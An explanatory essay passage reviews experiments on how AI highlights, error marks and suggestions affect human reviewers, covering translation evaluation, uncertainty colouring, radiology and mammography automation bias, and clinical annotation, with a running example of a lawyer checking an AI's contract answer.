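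It is therefore surprising that people still accepted 48% of the conflicted sentences when red marks were available. Some may have read both sides and found the support more convincing, and they may often have been right. In the collection the answers came from, about 97% of the contradicting evidence is text that annotators wrote for the purpose and the researchers mixed in with the real documents. One answer in the collection correctly states that a drug is approved for certain forms of acute myeloid leukaemia, but the added text names a different leukaemia. Someone who knew the drug would have good reason to keep the sentence, but the scoring would count that as a mistake. The study measures whether people notice and act on a conflict, which isn't always the same as whether they reject a false statement.

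Chu and colleagues also built a model to place the marks automatically. It found 18 of the 24 naturally occurring conflicts in their test set. Suppose people treated the conflicts it missed as they treated conflicts with support marks only. They would then reject

0.75 × 51.9% + 0.25 × 23.4% ≈ 45%

of the conflicted sentences, which is still well above the 28% without marks. This ignores any harm from red marks in the wrong place.

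Two colours also leave out cases where the source doesn't settle the matter. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes an interface that labels evidence as supporting, contradicting or insufficient. In a user study, it worked better for checking summaries than asking a language model directly. But the interface also arranged the documents spatially and split sentences into separate claims, so the labels may not be the reason it worked better.

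### Filling in error marks for translation reviewers

Much of the evidence on error marks comes from translation. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for judging translation quality. A reviewer first marks each faulty stretch of text as a minor or major error, then scores the passage from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view.

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had GPT-4 fill in the error marks beforehand, because reviewers spend much of their time scanning for errors. Professional translators could delete a mark, move it, change its severity or add others, and they still chose the score themselves. The passages were English-to-German translations averaging 18 words.

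The researchers chose a system that tended to mark too much, because deleting a false mark is quicker than scanning the whole translation for an error the system missed. They accepted lower precision to get higher recall.

| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Seconds per marked error | 71 | 31 |
| Seconds per passage | 58 | 52 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |

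Time per marked error fell by 56%, but time per passage fell by only 10%. Most of the apparent saving arises because the AI put more marks on each passage, so the same working time is divided among more errors. Over 1,000 passages, the reviewers would save about an hour and 40 minutes out of 16 hours. (The published 71 seconds must also rest on some other kind of average, since 58 seconds divided by 0.45 errors is 129.)

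Time per error is a poor measure because people differ so much in how many errors they mark. In the study by Kocmi and colleagues, eight bilingual annotators marked 0.45 errors per passage and ten translators marked 1.00, both without AI marks. An earlier group of professionals, who used a more detailed method, marked 3.37. At 58 seconds a passage, the translators would take 58 seconds per error and the professionals 17. The comparison between 0.45 and 1.63 therefore mixes the effect of the AI with a difference between bilingual annotators and translators.

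Some of the AI's extra marks probably fell on real errors, since people working unaided apparently missed many. The errors the professionals marked overlapped with 93% of those the eight annotators had marked, but the annotators' marks overlapped with only 29% of the professionals'.

### Testing the reviewers for automation bias

Zouhar and colleagues tested whether reviewers neglected unmarked text by planting unmarked errors in some translations. In one, "again yesterday" became "squirrels are never". Reviewers with AI marks caught 71% of the planted errors, while reviewers without marks caught 56%.

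That is reassuring, but only about obvious errors. Even someone skimming will notice a phrase about squirrels in a sentence about a meeting, but they may miss that a "not" has been left out. The two groups also had different backgrounds. On another measure, the group with AI marks did worse. They scored the corrupted version lower than the original in 76% of cases, compared with 86% for the group without marks.

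Reviewers also seem to have stayed alert. They changed the AI's marks as often at the end of the work as at the beginning. They accepted 84% of its marks in the document just before one with a planted error, but 73% in the document just after, so the AI's failure seems to have made them somewhat more careful.

The AI marked nothing in 24% of the passages, and reviewers added no marks to 88% of those. This may mean that the AI rarely missed an error, as Zouhar and colleagues infer, or that reviewers glanced at unmarked passages and moved on. The researchers propose skipping these passages, which would save nearly a quarter of the budget and reverse the order of only one pair of translation systems. That is reasonable for ranking systems, where a few missed errors hardly affect an average, but it would not suit a lawyer, because reviewers found errors in 12% of these passages.

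AI marks also made reviewers agree more with one another, raising the correlation between their scores from 0.38 to 0.53. But people who see the same marks can share the same mistakes, as with the highlighted news summaries. GPT-4's own translations ranked first both by GPT-4's marks and by the scores of reviewers who worked from them, and Zouhar and colleagues warn that the method favours systems built on the model that supplies the marks.

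### Colouring the numbers an AI is unsure of

Error marks can also come from the AI's own uncertainty. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 120 online workers to use a search tool built on GPT-3 to choose the car with more cargo space for its length. Each worker made three choices. The tool's answers were largely correct for the first two, but its first response on the third often contained a wrong measurement.

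One group saw plain text. A second saw red highlights on numbers to which the model had given a probability of 50% or less as it wrote. A third saw the same red highlights, plus green ones on all the other numbers. On the third choice, 26% of the plain-text group picked the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red highlights and 58% of those who saw both colours. Accuracy on the first two choices was high in every group.

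The highlights worked by prompting people to ask again. Among workers who began by asking the tool to compare both cars at once, 15 of 31 with highlights asked again on the third choice, compared with 2 of 19 without them. Only 5 of 24 workers with highlights had asked again on the second choice, when the answer was already right, so little effort was wasted.

Conditions were unusually favourable, though, because the researchers had supplied the model with correct measurements for everything except the first query of the third choice. The red marks therefore appeared mainly where the answer was likely to be wrong, and asking the tool again would usually correct it. But many real errors come with high confidence and are repeated when the user asks again. Spatharioti and colleagues also note that a model's probabilities may not match how often it is right, and that training on human preferences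 can widen that gap.

In a later experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often, but didn't make them better at detecting its errors. This may differ from the car experiment's result because each car choice depended on a few numbers, so a red mark on one of them gave people reason to doubt the whole answer. In a longer answer, a few marked words might make the rest look safe. Marking uncertainty on relations, in the same 2026 experiment, led people to open fewer links and run fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the marks instead of checking for themselves.

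### False alarms

Error marks waste time when they are wrong, and people may start to ignore them. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations into Italian or Dutch. Some worked without marks, some with marks from one of two automatic methods, and some with marks on words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed. The researchers also planted 13 serious errors. Translators with marks corrected 16% to 20% more of these, but no type of mark made people consistently faster. Several translators found the marks distracting, and one commented that "they often weren't actual mistakes". Even the marks based on earlier translators' changes got little praise.

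Human-made error marks can be unreliable too. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), people marked errors in summaries, and experts who reviewed a sample of the marked passages found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that people marked information as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in a long source. If so, false marks will be most common where evidence is hard to find, which is also where they take a reviewer longest to dismiss.

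When real errors are rarer, a larger share of the marks are false alarms. In tests, 91% of the contradiction marks placed by Chu and colleagues' model were correct, but only about 28 of every 1,000 conflicts in the test material occurred naturally. The rest were constructed. For every 1,000 conflicts, the model would correctly mark about 878 and add about 91 false marks. At its success rate on natural conflicts, it would find 21 of the 28. If the constructed conflicts were removed and all 91 false marks remained, fewer than one mark in five would be right. The real share may be higher, because some of the false marks probably fell on the constructed text. But if four out of five marks were mistaken, a lawyer would soon stop reading them.

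A correct mark can also fail to help if the reader can't evaluate the text it marks. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share. Each person decided first without help and then with one of four aids. Error marks on the Spanish text were the only aid that did not significantly improve decisions. People who saw them were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 71.6% for people who saw the Spanish translated back into English. The most accurate group, at 76.5%, saw a table of questions about the text, answered once from the original and once from the back-translation. Both the back-translation and the table let people compare meanings in English. A client who sees a red mark on "material breach" may similarly not understand the term well enough to judge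 the mark.

### Neglect of the unmarked text

Marks of any kind may lead people to neglect what is unmarked, as boxes on mammograms do. The Dutch results from Sarti and colleagues are weak evidence of this. The published rates imply that translators who saw marks based on earlier translators' changes edited about 26% of the marked characters and 6% of the unmarked ones. Translators who saw no marks edited about 28% and 11% of the characters in the same stretches of text. The marks didn't increase editing where they appeared, and editing elsewhere fell by nearly half.

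By contrast, Italian translators who saw marks edited 37% of the marked characters and 8% of the unmarked ones, while those who saw none edited 18% and 3%. Each group had only three translators per language, so individual habits could explain either pattern. Fewer edits also don't necessarily mean more missed errors, since many edits are matters of taste.

Neglect matters more when the marks have low recall. Let *r* be the share of errors that are marked, *g* the increase in the share of marked errors that people catch, and *l* the decrease in the share of unmarked errors that they catch. Marks help people catch more errors overall if

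*r* × *g* > (1 − *r*) × *l*

In the eTracer study, *g* was 24 points compared with having no marks. People without marks rejected only 27.9% of conflicted sentences, so *l* could be at most 27.9 points. Even in that worst case, people would catch more conflicts with contradiction marks than without them if the marks covered more than about 54% of conflicts, and the researchers' model found 75% of the natural ones. The margin would be smaller for careful reviewers. If they already caught 80% of conflicts without marks, *g* could be at most 20 points and *l* could be as high as 80, so in the worst case *r* would have to exceed 80%.

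### Choosing between the marks

The best kind of mark probably depends on how the AI goes wrong. If it invents a right to leave the contract, a support mark may be enough, because there will be no real clause to highlight and the lawyer can notice the gap. If it overlooks an amendment, the termination clause will still support the answer, so only a contradiction mark on the amendment will reveal the conflict. If it finds both clauses but miscounts the notice period, every quotation will be accurate, so the calculation needs an error mark. Nobody has compared the three kinds of mark on all three kinds of mistake.

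Such a comparison would need marks from a working system, because perfect marks wouldn't show the harm false alarms do. Errors should be about as rare as they are in practice, and some should be left unmarked. The study would also need a way to decide which answers are right without relying on the marks, and it should measure time per document. Including a group with no marks would show whether support marks make people miss conflicts, provided the conflicts were easy enough for unaided people to find some. Based on Chu and colleagues' figures, detecting a bias of 4.5 points would take about 300 people, ten times as many as they had.

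## Do experts gain from pointers, and do they resist wrong ones?

Most people in the experiments so far were students or online workers who were usually new to the material, whereas the lawyer has read hundreds of contracts. A trained reviewer needs less help finding the evidence and may be better at spotting a bad mark. But someone who has seen a tool get nearly everything right for years also has good reason to trust it. Radiology is the best place to see whether expertise or trust matters more, because radiologists have worked with marks on images since the late 1990s, and biopsies or later scans usually show who was right.

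### A box or a similar case

*Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment by Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. They tested 220 doctors, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor looked at each of eight chest X-rays before seeing a simulated AI's diagnosis of it. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. One group saw a box on the X-ray marking the region behind the diagnosis, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition beside the patient's own. Three expert radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation to imitate a good AI system.

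| | Box | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on right advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on wrong advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

Boxes clearly helped when the advice was right, but without two of the X-rays, their advantage shrinks from 7.5 points to under four. One showed a broken rib and the other a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. A location may help most in cases like these, because a picture of another patient's broken rib doesn't show which of this patient's ribs to look at.

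When the advice was wrong, the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance. The margin of error was about eight points, so the boxes could have lowered accuracy by ten points without the experiment detecting it. Even then, total accuracy would be higher with boxes whenever the AI was right more than about 60% of the time. But no group worked without advice, so the experiment can't show how many of the wrong diagnoses the AI caused, or whether doctors would have done better with no explanation at all.

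The researchers also found that boxes made doctors trust the AI more quickly, whether or not it was right. They measured how closely a doctor's diagnosis followed the advice per second spent considering it, and described the result as reliance without verification. This measure rises when doctors agree with the AI more often, but also when they agree equally often and decide sooner. When the advice was wrong, doctors with boxes gave a wrong diagnosis 76% of the time, compared with 74% for doctors without them, and spent 17% less time considering the advice. The higher score on wrong advice therefore seems to come mostly from speed, and some of that speed is harmless, because a box takes less time to look at than a second X-ray with a caption. It is more worrying that neither group slowed down for wrong advice by as much as a second.

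Radiologists saw a larger difference in usefulness between right and wrong advice than the other doctors did. When the advice was right, boxes helped radiologists only if the AI's stated confidence was below 80%, whereas they helped the other doctors only if it was 80% or more. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence swayed the other doctors, and that radiologists were especially sceptical of a similar case when the AI was unsure. Three-quarters of participants were still in residency, the first stage of specialist training, so the experiment provides little evidence about people with decades of practice.

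### Fewer missed cancers where there was no box

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, found what looks like the opposite, that a box protected radiologists from a wrong AI. They analysed the decisions of five radiologists about whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. They had no AI in the first session. In the others, a simulated AI labelled each X-ray "normal" or "abnormal", and it was wrong about four of the cancers and eight of the healthy patients.

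| What the radiologists saw | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly said "normal" | Needless scans requested when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI label | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI label, with a box if "abnormal" | 20.7% | 80.5% |

A box appeared only when the AI said "abnormal", so the fall in missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7% happened entirely on X-rays without a box. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, the box normally marked the evidence for a wrong diagnosis. The closest comparison to this is the needless scans, where the box surrounded healthy tissue and made no significant difference. In both experiments, a box supporting a wrong AI diagnosis neither clearly helped nor clearly harmed.

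Prinster's team also compared the box with a similar case, while Bernstein and colleagues compared it with a label that had no explanation. People could trust a box more quickly than a similar case and still be safer with a box than with no explanation.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a box on some X-rays helps radiologists with the others by saving effort. With less to search on the marked images, radiologists may have more attention left for the unmarked ones and be more willing to contradict the AI there. This is the first look at how pointers affect a whole session rather than a single case. The novices who searched for rare cancers had instead hurried past images without a box, but those images almost never contained a cancer, whereas about one in ten of the radiologists' unmarked X-rays did.

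The evidence for the workload explanation is thin. Five radiologists each judged four cancers per session, which makes 20 decisions, and the improvement amounts to two or three of them. The session with boxes also always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the X-rays for the fourth time. Practice, which removed most of the benefit of quotations in fact-checking, could have improved their results here even without the boxes. A fairer test would vary the order of the sessions and check whether the improvement grew as the radiologists tired during a session.

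Even with boxes, the radiologists missed far more of these cancers than they did without the AI, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. In one of the sessions without boxes, they were told that the AI's results would not be kept in the patient's file. They then requested needless scans in 80.5% of the cases that the AI had wrongly called abnormal, compared with 86.0% when they expected the results to be kept. Part of what looks like trust may therefore be reluctance to disagree with the AI on the record. A lawyer whose firm files the AI's answer next to the signed advice may feel the same reluctance.

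### When the AI gives the wrong grade

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known figures on the effect of experience. According to Sánchez's summary, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. They saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build their confidence in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

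| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the very experienced were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced. This gap would show only in the cases the AI got wrong, so a hospital that watched its staff work with a reliable AI might conclude that juniors were as good as seniors.

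Radiologists in both columns saw a suggestion, so the fall from 82.3% to 45.5% combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If right suggestions helped at all, the harm alone must be smaller than that fall. The experiment also doesn't show the effect of a wrong grade without any location mark. RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* includes pictures of the interface, which displayed the AI's result as a heatmap that could be switched off.

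*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), a pilot study by an overlapping team, compared suggestions with and without a heatmap. In it, 92 radiologists graded both breasts on 15 mammograms, and eight of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong. Some radiologists could see only the suggestion, some could also open a heatmap, and some could open the heatmap and a chart of the features behind the grade. Across the whole study, radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Neither the heatmap nor the chart significantly affected their errors.

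The radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they could, usually before they looked at the suggested grade, and kept it open for about ten seconds. But a senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by marking the areas most likely to look diseased, and six of the eight wrong suggestions were off by only one grade. The radiologists probably had trouble deciding how suspicious an area looked, and a heatmap does little to help someone who is already looking at the right place. The groups were also small, at around 13 people each if the researchers divided them evenly, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

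Experience made no significant difference in the pilot. That may be because few participants had much recent practice, and more than half read fewer than ten mammograms a week. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports that more experienced pathologists depended less on an AI when they estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample. The 28 experts made each estimate once alone and once with the AI. Bad advice overturned correct judgments at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it was linked to larger drops in performance.

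General training in AI does not replace experience with the task. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received language-model suggestions with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors.

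### Where experts look

In *The effect of computer-aided detection markers on visual search and reader performance*, Helbren, Fanshawe and colleagues (2015) tracked the eyes of 42 readers, 17 of them experienced, as they watched videos that moved through the inside of the bowel. Each of the 15 examinations contained one polyp, a growth on the bowel wall, and existed in two versions, with and without a computer's mark. With the marks, readers looked at the polyp only about a tenth of a second sooner (a median of 0.48 seconds instead of 0.58), but they identified 87% of the polyps instead of 74%.

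A tenth of a second matters more here than on a still image, because the polyp soon moves off the screen. The marks generally affected inexperienced readers' gaze more than experienced readers'. Steve Halligan, one of the researchers, told AuntMinnieEurope that experienced readers may be less distracted because they know the software misses polyps and so keep scanning the rest of the surface. The experiment couldn't test whether this helps them catch polyps the software misses, because no video contained a second, unmarked polyp.

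*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports a 2025 experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, with and without a commercial AI that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. According to RSNA, the radiologists detected cancer more accurately with the AI and spent more time on the regions that contained real lesions. Accuracy here means the chance that a reader would rate a random scan with cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy one. The share of cancers they reported and the share of healthy women they cleared did not clearly change. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, a trade article, adds that their eyes covered less of the breast with the AI, and that reading took about as long (30.8 seconds, against 29.4 without it).

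So the marks narrowed these experts' search, as they had for novices looking for letters, but the experts were better at judging what they saw. These averages don't show what happened when the AI missed a cancer.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, looked separately at the cases the AI got wrong. Ten screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 sets of mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The researchers chose the set so that the AI missed 14 cancers and flagged 14 healthy women. On the missed cancers, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% (ten of the 14) without the AI to 39% (five or six) with it.

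Readers' eye movements don't fully explain why they missed more cancers with the AI on those images. They fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it, a reduction of about 6%, while their detection rate fell by nearly half. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and judged it harmless because the AI had not flagged it. The novices in Kunar and colleagues' study also misjudged cancers more often when the box was somewhere else.

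The same readers were not misled by false marks. With the AI, they correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women it had marked, compared with 21% when they worked alone. The opposite happened to the radiologists who were told that a healthy X-ray was "abnormal". The reason may be that each mark in Taib and colleagues' experiment came with a score out of 100, and the system displayed anything that scored ten or more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the example of a healthy woman whose marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall when reading her images alone, but only two did so with the AI. A low score means that the marked area is probably harmless, so readers could clear her by agreeing with the AI instead of resisting it.

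In an editorial that Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes, the radiologist Paola Clauser similarly noted that experienced readers judged false marks well but did poorly when the AI had missed a cancer. Experts can compare a visible mark with what they know, but when a cancer is unmarked, they have no mark to question. They have also learned from years of good results that no mark usually means no cancer. The lawyer faces the same problem with the unmarked amendment.

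False marks still slow readers down. Readers took a median of 25 seconds when there were no marks and 34 seconds when there were four or more. Lowering the threshold so that the AI misses fewer cancers could therefore make readers slower on all the other cases.

### Better judgment but fewer cancers found

Experts can detect fewer cancers without becoming worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three breast radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half with cancer. The radiologists read them first without AI, then six weeks later with an AI system's location marks, scores and overall verdict. The system was made by the same company as the one in Taib and colleagues' experiment. Two radiologists read each case and discussed it if either had flagged it.

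| | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers recalled | 81% | 75% | 69% |
| Healthy women cleared | 67% | 86% | 96% |
| Average reading time | 21 seconds | 13 seconds | |

With the AI, the radiologists found 16 cancers that they had missed without it but missed 39 that they had found, a net loss of 23. They also cleared 71 more healthy women. Their d′, calculated from the published counts, rose from 1.33 to 1.75, so they became better at telling women with cancer from healthy women. But they went from leaning slightly towards recall to leaning slightly against it, which accounts for the net loss of cancers found.

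In an earlier study, researchers had set the AI's threshold to match the average radiologist in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare and few women should be recalled. Without the AI, the radiologists cleared fewer of the healthy women than the hospital's original readers, who had cleared 98% of them, apparently because they had adapted to a set in which half the women had cancer. With the AI, they moved part of the way back toward the screening threshold. That shift would be useful in routine screening but could be dangerous in a clinic for women with symptoms. A new tool can therefore move experts toward its own threshold, whether or not that threshold suits their patients.

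The AI swayed the radiologists most when their own evidence was weakest. Across the two reading positions, they changed 168 readings from suspicious to clear after seeing the AI's information, and 161 of those had been in the lowest of the three suspicious grades. They almost never cleared a lesion they had rated as probably or definitely cancer. About a third of the changes were mistakes. A second opinion is most useful when an expert's own evidence is weak, but that is also when it is hardest to tell a good opinion from a bad one.

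### Experts who mark up text

Evidence on experts who read documents is scarcer. In *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*, Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues (2019) tested RobotReviewer with 41 people experienced in reviewing medical research. The participants judged whether the methods of published trials risked bias, for instance because doctors could have influenced which patients got the treatment. For some articles, the system suggested a judgment and highlighted the sentences supporting it.

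Reviewers took an average of 755 seconds per article with the suggestions and 824 without them. They accepted 91% of the system's judgments but left only 62% of its highlights unchanged, so they were evidently willing to correct the evidence while keeping the conclusion. Perhaps the judgments were mostly right and the highlights needed only small corrections, or perhaps reviewers examined the highlights more critically than the judgments. We can't tell which from the acceptance rate alone, because it doesn't show how many of the accepted judgments were wrong.

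In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 clinicians to find medical concepts in patients' notes and attach a standard label to each. In one version, the clinicians selected the words and the system recommended labels. In another, the system had already marked the words and filled in the labels. The clinicians generally learned when to rely on the system and when to use their own judgment. But with the pre-filled version, they accepted some marks that should not have been there and added fewer of their own where the system had missed something.

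That second change is the textual equivalent of the unmarked cancer. A possible remedy, though it takes more time, is to have the expert find the passage and the system help interpret it. The lawyer would choose the clauses that bear on ending the contract and only then see the AI's interpretation of them. The pre-filled version is closer to what most commercial tools do now.

### Real patients and lasting effects

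Nearly all of these experiments included far more AI errors than would occur in a clinic, so they show how experts can go wrong but not how often. Trials with patients are more encouraging. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 people having a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Software that marked possible growths during the examination raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the gain came from growths under a centimetre, which are easy to overlook but quick to check once pointed out.

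Breast screening improved too. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. It did not increase the number of cancers that appeared between screening rounds, and it cut the reading workload by 44%. But the trial compared two ways of organising the whole service, so the gain can't be credited to marks on the images alone.

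These trials measured how doctors performed with the marks, while a study at four Polish centres measured how 19 experienced endoscopists performed without them. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those performed without it in the three months after. Sánchez cautions that the patients may have differed or something else may have changed, since the study didn't randomly assign doctors or patients to the two periods. But if the decline is real, using the tool can weaken the protection that experience gives. Sánchez proposes regularly testing doctors' unaided performance. A law firm could do the same by occasionally giving its lawyers a contract without highlights and checking whether they find an amendment on page sixty.
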